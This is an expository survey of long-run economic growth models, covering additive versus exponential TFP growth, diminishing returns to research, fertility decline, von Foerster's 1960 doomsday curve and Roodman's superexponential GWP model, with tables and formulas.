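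Electricity is the usual precedent. Inventors made the main discoveries in the late nineteenth century, but much of the resulting progress came between 1928 and 1950, according to Gordon. Furman sees a similar pattern with AI. He says some firms have hired people to explore AI but have not yet produced more, most have not used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent have already made large gains.

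The J-curve, though, has the same problem as mismeasurement in explaining the slow growth of 2007 to 2019. A constant share of uncounted investment lowers the level of measured output but not its growth, so the share would have had to rise by about 16 percentage points to account for the slowdown. The J-curve is also hard to disprove while we wait for the gains. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, argues that a slow response of productivity shows neither that a technology has failed nor that a large jump is coming.

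### Growth by constant amounts

All these explanations assume that there is a slowdown to explain. Philippon thinks economists have been using the wrong yardstick. The usual assumption is that TFP grows exponentially:

A(t+τ) = A(t) × (1 + g)^τ

A(t) is TFP in year t, τ is the number of years that pass, and g is a constant growth rate. In the additive model, TFP instead rises by a constant amount b each year:

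A(t+τ) = A(t) + b × τ

The growth rate is then b/A(t), which falls as TFP rises. Suppose TFP starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, so it grows 2 percent in the first year. After 50 years TFP has doubled, and the same gain of 0.02 raises it by only 1 percent.

| Years | TFP, exponential at 2 percent | TFP, additive | Additive growth rate, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.3 |
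| 50 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 3.00 | 0.7 |

When TFP grows by constant amounts, living standards rise by increasing amounts, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to build more capital. In the long run, output per worker is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP and α is the capital share, or to A^1.5 if α is one third. Doubling TFP then raises output per worker 2.8-fold. The growth rate of output per worker halves, but the yearly gain in dollars gets larger. In the formula from the first section, applied to output per person, the scale effect B is about −0.67, which puts Philippon's version between the slowing baseline (−0.5) and the additive baseline (−1).

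Philippon estimates that US TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That implies annual growth of 2.5 percent at the start and about 1 percent after 60 years, which is close to what happened.

He also makes a theoretical argument against the exponential model, in which new ideas multiply existing knowledge and a head start therefore keeps growing. He calculates that if the US productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, GDP today would be twice as large under the exponential model. Under the additive model it would be about 15 percent larger, which he finds much easier to believe.

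### The forecasting tests

Both models fit past data well because, when growth is moderate, a straight line and an exponential curve look similar for decades. Philippon therefore compares their forecasts. In his simplest test, he fits each model to US TFP data from 1947 to 1983 and extends it to 2019. The additive forecast stays close to actual TFP, while the exponential one ends up far too high.

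He then repeats the exercise year by year, estimating the trend from earlier data and forecasting ten or twenty years ahead. For the US from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's errors are 25 to 40 percent larger than the additive model's. For 23 countries, mostly rich ones, they are 30 to 60 percent larger on average, and the additive model does better in every country.

The additive model's better fit could be luck. A later version of *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) tests this by simulating 5,000 histories of 73 years in which TFP grows exponentially, with random ups and downs like those in the US data. The additive model outperformed the exponential model by as much as it does in the real data in about 2 percent of all the histories, and in about 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow in the second half. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled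 out.

Which countries have a productivity problem also depends on how growth is measured. The table gives the average yearly gain in TFP as a percentage of the US level in 1947.

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

By this measure the US has not slowed, but the euro area and Japan have slowed by more than Philippon thinks the end of catch-up growth can explain.

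*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) contains the fullest test so far. (Jones here is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones of earlier sections.) The paper uses US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946, and lets the trend in each model drift over time, so that the exponential model can adapt to a slowdown. For each year, both models produce a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. A model scores well if it gave a high probability to the actual outcome.

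Jones and colleagues start by giving the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being better and update that probability as the scores accumulate. Because noisy data can produce misleadingly large differences in scores, they count each difference at a quarter of its value. The additive model's probability stays near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then rises to nearly 100 percent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Its average squared error is less than half that of the exponential model. The result holds under several changes to the method, including one that allows the exponential model two sudden changes in its growth rate and the additive model only one change in its yearly gain.

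It takes many years of data to tell the models apart, which helps to explain why economists adopted the exponential one. When Jones and colleagues use only the data that Solow had in 1957, which cover 1909 to 1949, the probabilities assigned to the models barely change.

They also compared both models with professional forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked for ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992. When converted into TFP, these forecasts fit the additive model much better than the exponential one. Forecasts by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers also fit it better, except for some optimistic ones from 2017 to 2021. Where the survey and the additive model disagreed, the additive model was closer to the outcome. This does not show that forecasters believe in additive growth, because someone who keeps lowering an exponential forecast after each disappointment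 would produce similar numbers.

The choice of model makes a moderate difference to forecasts for the next few decades. With hours worked held constant, US GDP doubles between 2020 and 2060 in Philippon's exponential forecast, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times the 2020 level. In his additive forecast, it grows to 1.59 times the 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76.

### Doubts about the additive result

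The tests compare only two models, and the truth may lie between them, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They claim that a straight line is a useful approximation and that strongly exponential growth fits badly, but they could not reject a model with a slight upward curve. The evidence is therefore stronger for a fall in percentage TFP growth than for exactly constant yearly gains.

The international evidence is also weaker than 23 independent tests would be, because the countries share much of their technology. Most of them were catching up with the US after the war, so their growth would have slowed anyway. In the 2026 paper, the additive model's typical error is smaller in 22 of the 23 countries. The exception is Ireland in the text but Greece in the country table.

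The result also depends on what economists count as technology. Philippon's preferred TFP series includes the benefits of better education. When he removes them, the yearly gains drift slightly downwards, although the drift is small enough to be chance. If he then measures technology as Z, the labour-equivalent scale of the Solow model, the gains are constant again. We cannot tell from the data whether TFP with education or Z without it is the right measure. The yearly improvement in living standards keeps getting larger if TFP grows by constant amounts, but if Z does, it settles at a constant amount once education stops improving.

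Horii accepts that quantities may not grow exponentially but shows that GDP still can. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by comparing neighbouring years at a common set of prices, then multiplying the yearly growth rates together. For example, the output of every new product might grow by 7 percent a year for ten years, doubling, and then stay flat. If people always spend half their money on products less than ten years old, GDP would grow by about 3.5 percent a year indefinitely, even though no product's output more than doubles. Steady GDP growth would then require only a constant flow of new products and customers who keep moving to them, not a particular strength in how ideas build on each other. This is a possible mechanism for the steady baseline, but it does not test that baseline or explain why measured TFP growth has fallen.

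### Breaks in the trend

Constant gains cannot describe all of history. If TFP had always grown by the same yearly amount as it did around 1890, it would have been zero in 1831. Philippon therefore looks for dates when the yearly gain changed, and finds three since 1550, using Britain as the frontier until 1930 and the US afterwards.

| Era | Yearly gain in TFP (1930 level = 100) | Growth rate at the start, percent | Growth rate at the end, percent |
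|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Since 1930 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.9 (in 2020) |

He links the last two breaks to industrial technologies, and the 1930 break in particular to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. The earliest break is the least certain because he has to estimate TFP before 1890 from British output per person without data on hours, so the break may simply reflect people working more. The size of the 1930 break is also uncertain, because it coincides with his switch from British to American data. US data alone show a break at about the same time, but with the yearly gain rising a little more than threefold rather than ninefold.

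Additive growth thus describes TFP well within an era but is little help in predicting when the next one will begin. In Philippon's combined model, the yearly gain usually stays the same, but there is a small chance that a new general-purpose technology resets it to some fraction of current TFP. Based on the three breaks, he puts that chance at 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which implies an 11 to 21 percent chance of a new era beginning between 2026 and 2050, and 31 to 52 percent by 2100. These figures are rough because they rest on so few breaks, but they are far from zero. A break as large as the one in the US data around 1930 would raise TFP growth from about 0.9 percent a year to about 3 percent.

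So someone can accept the additive result and still think there is a substantial chance of a jump. Horii notes that GDP in Philippon's model can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if new eras keep arriving and their yearly gains rise exponentially. Philippon leaves open whether the gain from a technology lasts or fades. He speculates that growth was slow in the late 1970s because the effect of electricity was waning, and that it later picked up because information technology arrived.

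Recent US productivity growth does not fit the current trend well. With Philippon's yearly gain for US businesses and a capital share of one third, output per hour should have grown by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, which matches the actual rate. It should have grown by about 1.3 percent a year since then, but has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019. This could be the start of a new era, but productivity also rose well above the additive trend around 2000 and then fell back. We may not know for some time. Philippon estimates that a statistician tracking British output after the break of 1830 would not have recognised the break until about 1850.

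## Diminishing returns to research

Additive growth describes how TFP has risen within each era, but does not explain why each further percentage gain takes longer than the last. One explanation, which the semi-endogenous growth model assumes, is that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The model is "endogenous" because, unlike the Solow model, it includes the research that produces new technology. It is only "semi" endogenous because lasting growth still depends on something outside the model, usually population growth.

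### The model step by step

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) begins with the fact, emphasised by the economist Paul Romer, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use copies of the same spreadsheet program. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, and more researchers find more ideas.

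The central equation is

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is technology, S is research effort (roughly the number of researchers) and c is a constant. If we measure A on the labour-equivalent scale of the Solow model, where it was called Z, output per person grows at the same rate as A in the long run.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Once technology has doubled, the same researchers achieve half the original growth rate if β is 1, and less than an eighth of it if β is 3.1.

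Technology can grow at a constant rate only if S^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that they cancel out. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Therefore

long-run growth of A = λ × growth of research effort / β

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, research effort that grows by 1 percent a year sustains technology growth of about 0.3 percent a year. To sustain 1 percent, research effort would have to grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling every 23 years.

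A one-time increase in research has only a temporary effect on growth. If a country doubles its number of researchers and λ is 1, technology at first grows twice as fast, but ideas become harder to find sooner, and growth falls back. The country keeps the higher level of technology. Jones calculates that when technology is growing by 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent, half of the difference disappears in 14 years if β is 3, but in 203 years if β is 0.2. So we need to know β to predict both when a slowdown would arrive and how far growth would fall.

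Better researchers cannot replace more researchers indefinitely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years make the researcher about 2.7 times as productive, but the gains stop when education stops getting longer. For quality to keep growing exponentially, people whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour in school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

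### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether β is zero. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. If λ is 1 and ideas are not getting harder to find, research productivity should stay constant. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise for scientists would not count as more research.

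In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed level or fallen. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. We can estimate β by dividing this rate of decline by the growth rate of TFP, which averaged about 1.6 percent a year. This gives a β of about 3.1.

The figures for the whole economy could also be explained by researchers spreading out over a growing number of products, so that each product gets no more research than before and improves at the same rate. Some growth models assume this to keep β at zero for each product. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for individual technologies.

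Computer chips are the clearest case. From 1971, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Firms such as Intel and Samsung maintained this pace by greatly expanding their research. Bloom and colleagues find that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by 6 or 7 percent a year while the technology grew by 35 percent, so β is about 0.2. Chip ideas became harder to find, but a 1 percent gain in chip density raised the difficulty far less than a 1 percent gain in TFP did in the whole economy.

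Corn and soybeans are at the other extreme, with β around 6 or 7. At 6.5, research effort has to grow by 6.5 percent a year for yields to grow by 1 percent a year. The results for cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual companies also point to diminishing returns. The average β across the cases is about 3, close to the figure for the whole economy.

### Problems with measuring research and its results

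Official figures probably miss a lot of research. Jones gives the example of the work that goes into starting a new firm. If the figures always missed the same share, measured growth in research effort would be accurate, and so would β. But companies may have moved invention into laboratories from workshops, where it wasn't counted as research. In that case, the 23-fold increase is too large. If the true increase was only tenfold, β would be about 2.4, lower but still far from zero.

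Counting foreign research could push the estimate in the other direction. American companies also use ideas from Germany, Japan and China, and economists don't know how much of the research there to include. If the relevant foreign research grew faster than American research, β is higher than the estimate based on American figures alone.

TFP is also a poor measure of new ideas. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although neither country can have lost its stock of ideas. Jones attributes the decline to misallocation, with workers and capital ending up in less productive uses. The statistics may also miss improvements in the quality of goods. However, if β were zero and λ were 1, a 23-fold increase in research effort should have raised TFP growth 23-fold, for example from 1 percent a year to 23 percent. It is hard to imagine measurement errors large enough to hide that. Research on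 chip density also shows diminishing returns, and chip density is much easier to measure than new ideas.

Nobody can observe λ directly, so any estimate of β depends on the value assumed for λ. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) estimates from the same data that β is about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is three quarters. The ratio of λ to β is about one third in both cases, so the long-run forecast hardly changes.

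Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if we measure progress in percentages, but questions why we should measure it that way. This objection is similar to Philippon's.

For the whole economy, though, switching to constant amounts does not remove the problem. If λ is 1, each researcher adds an amount proportional to A^(1−β), or A^(−2.1) when β is 3.1. When technology doubles, each researcher adds less than a quarter as much as before. The objection is correct for chips, because β is below 1. When chip density doubles, each researcher adds about 1.7 times as many transistors to a chip as before.

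The more serious doubt is whether the research that economists count causes most growth. Research has risen greatly while growth has stayed steady, which might also mean that most growth comes from other sources, such as learning on the job or better management. If so, a slowdown in research would hurt growth less than the model predicts. The evidence that measured research has become less productive is strong, but the evidence for using that decline to forecast growth is weaker.

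### How much past growth came from one-time changes

Roodman's objection to the model is that US output per person kept growing at a steady rate while population growth fell. Jones answers this by separating population growth from changes that raise output only once. The table shows his rough accounting for US growth of about 2 percent a year since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Contribution, percentage points a year | Why it cannot last, or can |
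|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People cannot spend ever more years in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Less misallocation | 0.3 | The gain ends when people and capital are in their best uses |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More researchers because of population growth | 0.3 | It lasts as long as the population grows |

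Capital contributed almost nothing because it grew in step with output. More than 80 percent of growth came from changes that must eventually end.

Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or slightly less than a year per decade. If an extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, this added roughly 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. The increase in schooling has mostly ended. About 85 percent of young Americans finish high school and a third complete a four-year degree, and both shares have been level since the 1990s. Women entering paid work raised the share of the population with jobs from about 55 to 62 percent.

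The other figures are less certain. The 0.3 points for misallocation come from research by Hsieh and colleagues on the better use of talent. Jones also cites Bils, Klenow and Ruane, who find that American manufacturing has allocated resources less efficiently over time, although at least two thirds of that decline may be measurement error.

The remaining 1.0 point comes from new ideas, and Jones divides it between population growth and the rising share of workers in research. He assumes that 1 percent more researchers eventually produce 0.33 percent more technology. Since the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, population growth accounts for 0.33 points. The other 0.67 points require the share of workers in research to have grown by 2 percent a year. If 1 percent more researchers instead produced 0.5 percent more technology, population growth would account for 0.5 points, still only a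 quarter of total growth. The conclusion that most growth came from one-time changes therefore does not depend much on this assumption.

If all the one-time changes stopped and the labour force kept growing by 1 percent a year, output per person would eventually grow by only 0.33 percent a year, far below the 2 percent in the steady baseline. But Jones's accounting shows why the lower figure could be a poor forecast for the next few decades. American growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, so a forecast made in the 1970s of a quick return to that rate would have been wrong.

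The share of workers who do research, the largest one-time source of growth, can also keep rising. If it is 1 percent today and grows by 2 percent a year, it will be only about 4 percent in 2100. Many talented people may also not have had the chance to become researchers. Jones expects some of them to come from China and India, and more women to become inventors as the barriers that kept them out fall. These sources could postpone a slowdown for decades, although they too must end.

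### Falling fertility

In Jones's accounting, population growth is the only source of economic growth that can last indefinitely, but it may end too. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to sustain itself without immigration. In the 2019 UN figures that Jones uses, the average is 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a whole, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

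If the population stays constant, researchers keep finding ideas and living standards rise without limit, although more and more slowly. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, fewer researchers each year look for ideas that are harder to find, and living standards approach a ceiling. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. It happens even if β = 0, because constant percentage growth would require a constant number of researchers.

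Jones calculates the ceiling on income per person when the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and TFP growth starts at 1 percent. With the usual estimates of diminishing returns, the ceiling is 60 to 90 percent above present income. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would be about 170 percent above. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for technology to rise halfway to its ceiling, but those figures correspond to a population that shrinks by half a percent a year. At 1 percent a year, technology gets halfway in roughly 50 to 75 years, but its ceiling is lower than at half a percent.

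Jones shows that a shrinking population would become richer from having more machines per person only if it shrank faster than capital wears out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year at most, whereas capital wears out by at least 3 to 5 percent.

World population will not shrink that fast for a long time. The UN projects that it will peak in the 2080s and then fall by less than 0.1 percent a year to 2100. The table uses the UN's projections and some simpler assumptions about research effort. In every row, λ is 1, β is 3.1 and technology grows by 1 percent in 2026, which is roughly the average US TFP growth over the last half century, according to Jones.

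| Research effort | Technology growth in 2050, percent | Technology growth in 2100, percent | Technology in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3.1 percent a year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| Grows by 1 percent a year | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Grows with world population | 0.64 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Stays constant | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Shrinks by 1 percent a year | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.4 |

Most of the slowdown by 2050 is common to all of the lower four rows. Research effort grew by more than 4 percent a year in the twentieth century, and the biggest change would be the end of that expansion. Whether the number of researchers then grows or shrinks by 1 percent a year matters less this century, but afterwards it determines whether technology keeps improving.

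With constant research effort, the model also predicts a sharper slowdown than additive growth does, because its scale effect B for output per person is −3.1 rather than −1. Adding a constant amount to technology each year would require research effort to grow by about 2.1 percent for every 1 percent that technology advances. The additive trend may therefore have depended on growing research effort, and it would bend downwards if that growth stopped.

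The relevant population may be that of the countries that produce ideas, rather than the whole world's. People in Kenya and France benefit from ideas invented elsewhere, so a country's own population does not determine its growth. Many of the idea-producing countries now have low fertility, so their combined population could shrink well before the world's does. It could also grow if more countries started producing ideas.

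Fertility could recover as well. Jones mentions groups with many children, such as the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, whose fertility rate has been above seven in recent decades. If their descendants also have large families, such groups will make up a growing share of the population. Policy could help too, but in Jones's model a society that waits too long can get stuck with a shrinking population even if it later adopts the best available policy. This result depends on one model of how families choose to have children, so it is much less certain than the arithmetic of diminishing returns.

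### When research effort does not depend on people

In this model, growth slows by default as long as people do the research, because the number of researchers will not keep growing by several percent a year once the population levels off and the share of workers in research stops rising. But the researchers in the equation need not be people, and their number can depend on technology.

Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by k percent. S is then proportional to A^k, and the central equation becomes

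growth rate of A = constant × A^(λk − β)

Growth slows as technology improves if λk is less than β, and speeds up if λk is greater than β, because the extra research then more than makes up for ideas being harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, k has to be above 3.1 for growth to speed up, so a doubling of technology would have to increase research effort almost ninefold.

For most of history, k was probably well above zero, because better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This link between technology and population ended in the leading economies in the late nineteenth century, when people began having fewer children as they became richer. Machines that could do research, such as advanced AI, might restore a similar link, since better technology would let people build more of them.

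Roodman argues that accelerating growth and ideas getting harder to find conflict less than they seem to. If doubling capital and labour doubles output, then doubling technology as well more than doubles it. When people can reinvest output in all three, this feedback can speed up growth even though each unit of research improves technology by less.

The long historical record may still be hard to reconcile with a β of 3.1. Suppose income per person stayed constant before the industrial era, so GWP and population grew together. The scale effect for GWP would then be B = λ − β/k. If a third of output depended on a fixed supply of land, a 1 percent improvement in labour-equivalent technology would support 2 percent more people, so k would be 2. With λ = 1, Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B then implies a β of about 0.9, which means each researcher's contribution is nearly constant in absolute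 terms. With β at 3.1, B would have been negative and growth would have slowed. This calculation is only an illustration, since Roodman's data include the industrial era, when income per person rose.

The historical acceleration is evidence that returns to research have not always fallen as fast as they did in the twentieth century. But it does not undermine the twentieth-century estimate, because β may have changed, and writing, printing and universities may have made people better at finding ideas. It also gives little reason to expect faster growth while research depends on people, since higher output no longer leads to more people.

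## Growth that speeds up as the economy grows

The superexponential baseline assumes that the acceleration of the last 10,000 years is still the best guide to the future, and that the steady growth of the last century is a temporary departure. The idea first became famous as a forecast of world population that has since failed.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Most animal populations stop growing when they get crowded, as fruit flies in a jar do when they compete for food. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts the argument von Foerster and his students made that humans may be an exception, because they can communicate and form "coalitions" to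 solve problems. A larger population would then cooperate more and grow faster.

They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026 (2026.87), when population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until then halves. The scale effect, B, is also about 1. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, according to Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026). The estimate had a margin of about five years.

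The table compares the curve with actual mid-year population, except in the last row. The actual figures up to 2019 come from Roodman's data, and the last one is a UN figure reported by Selecciones (2026).

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
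| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, population was ahead of the forecast. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the curve only around 1993, but its growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier, which was a warning sign. The mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct. In 1993 the curve gave almost exactly the right population, but it implied growth of 3 percent a year when the actual rate was 1.5 percent.

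Von Foerster probably did not expect his prediction to come true. He defended the mathematics against critics and, according to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, never dropped his serious tone. But Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) points out that von Foerster's paper also discusses a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat that would keep population within limits. The paper recommended halving the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence about the judgement of von Foerster and his students, but it does show that a curve can fit 2,000 years of data and still go badly wrong within a few decades.

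### From more people to more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer built the idea into a model in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. He also assumed that income per person stays near subsistence, because population grows whenever there is more to eat. Each improvement in technology therefore supports more people, who produce still more inventions.

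Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years, by checking whether population grew faster in periods that began with more people. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order, but the sample is small, and the regions differed in much more than size.

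The same feedback can work through anything that people produce by reinvesting output, including machines and education. Roodman's summary of his research for Open Philanthropy illustrates this with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, all four grow by an amount equal to the economy's output. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The last column shows what would happen if technology never improved.

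| Generation | Labour, capital and education, each | Technology | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 36 | 4 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. With reinvestment in technology, output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. The example assumes that some of the extra output supports a larger population, and that any increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas is too slow to cancel the feedback.

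### The time to infinity

Superexponential growth of this kind follows the equation

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is GWP and dy/dt is the amount by which it increases per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the formula from the first section, in which the growth rate is s × y^B. If B is positive, we can work out when y becomes infinite by looking at y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as y grows. Its rate of change is

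d(y^(−B))/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × s × y^(1+B) = −B × s

The powers of y cancel, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero at a definite date. At that date y is infinite. The time this takes is today's value of y^(−B) divided by B × s. Since s × y^B is the current growth rate, the result is simply

years to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The table uses a B of 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate for the world economy.

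| Current growth, percent a year | Years until growth reaches 30 percent a year | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 26 |
| 3.5 | 46 | 52 |
| 2 | 85 | 91 |

An infinite number of doublings can fit into a limited time because each one takes 68 percent as long as the one before. Starting from 3.5 percent growth, the first doubling takes about 16 years, the second 11 and the third less than 8. All the doublings together take 52 years.

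The date is therefore very sensitive to the growth rate at the start. Halving it doubles the wait, even if B stays the same.

### Roodman's data and model

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. It applies the equation to GWP instead of population, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

Roodman estimates GWP by multiplying population by output per person. His population figures up to 1400 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For output per person, he mainly uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which begin in the year 1. He assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived at a subsistence level of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars. With a population of 4 million, that gives a GWP of $1.6 billion. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumes that output per person rose and fell with population.

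These growth rates follow from his data:

| Period | GWP at the start, billions of 1990 dollars | Growth, percent a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1,800 |
| 1–1500 | 78 | 0.08 | 830 |
| 1500–1820 | 274 | 0.3 | 220 |
| 1820–1913 | 741 | 1.4 | 49 |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 1.8 | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 16,009 | 3.4 | 21 |

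The acceleration is very large, but the oldest figures are partly guesswork. Roodman uses a published uncertainty range of plus or minus 100 percent for population in 10,000 BCE and 75 percent for the year 1, and gives the oldest observations about a third the weight of modern ones. His method of filling gaps can also get the direction of change wrong. It makes output per person fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

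Roodman then adds chance to the equation. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The term δ allows for losses, such as knowledge that people forget. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one affects everything that follows. For instance, if an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, GWP stays smaller for longer and later growth is slower. Unlike Kremer's method, Roodman's lets shocks build on each other in this way. It uses mathematics that economists developed for interest rates and share prices.

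The fitted model gives a probability distribution rather than a single forecast, and Roodman illustrates it by simulating thousands of alternative histories. In one, gross world product (GWP) reaches infinity before 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. Starting from GWP in 2019, the probability of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible.

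His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date at which projected GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years. Exponential growth, where B is zero, fits the data far worse. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE.

The result changes with the choice of data:

| Data | B | Median date for infinity |
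|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman leaves out the period before 10,000 BCE because human technology probably developed differently before people had language. Including it along with all the later data also gives the strange result that, starting from a million years ago, growth has a 98 percent chance of never taking off. He uses every tenth year after 1950 because short-term ups and downs in yearly figures could bias B downwards. He says he only mildly prefers this version, but the choice between yearly and ten-yearly data moves the date by 26 years.

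Roodman's forecast changes little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. When he reduced all his GWP figures in proportion to their uncertainty, which cut the oldest by nearly two thirds, the median date moved only to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. These tests do not show whether the pattern of growth within the ancient period is real. The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data can show this, and his objection is part of the case for growth in separate jumps.

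The population record can also be read as a series of phases rather than one smooth acceleration. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population at first grew exponentially, by only about 0.03 percent a year. Growth later sped up, but it did not follow a curve like von Foerster's until around 1700. That curve would reach infinity in 2030, so it cannot describe recent decades either.

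### Where the model fails

Growth since 1960 has not followed the pattern. Each new observation falls lower in the range Roodman's model predicts for it. The table compares average growth over each decade with the growth rate that his fitted equation gives at the start of that decade, ignoring shocks.

| Decade | Growth from the fitted equation, percent a year | Actual growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
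| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

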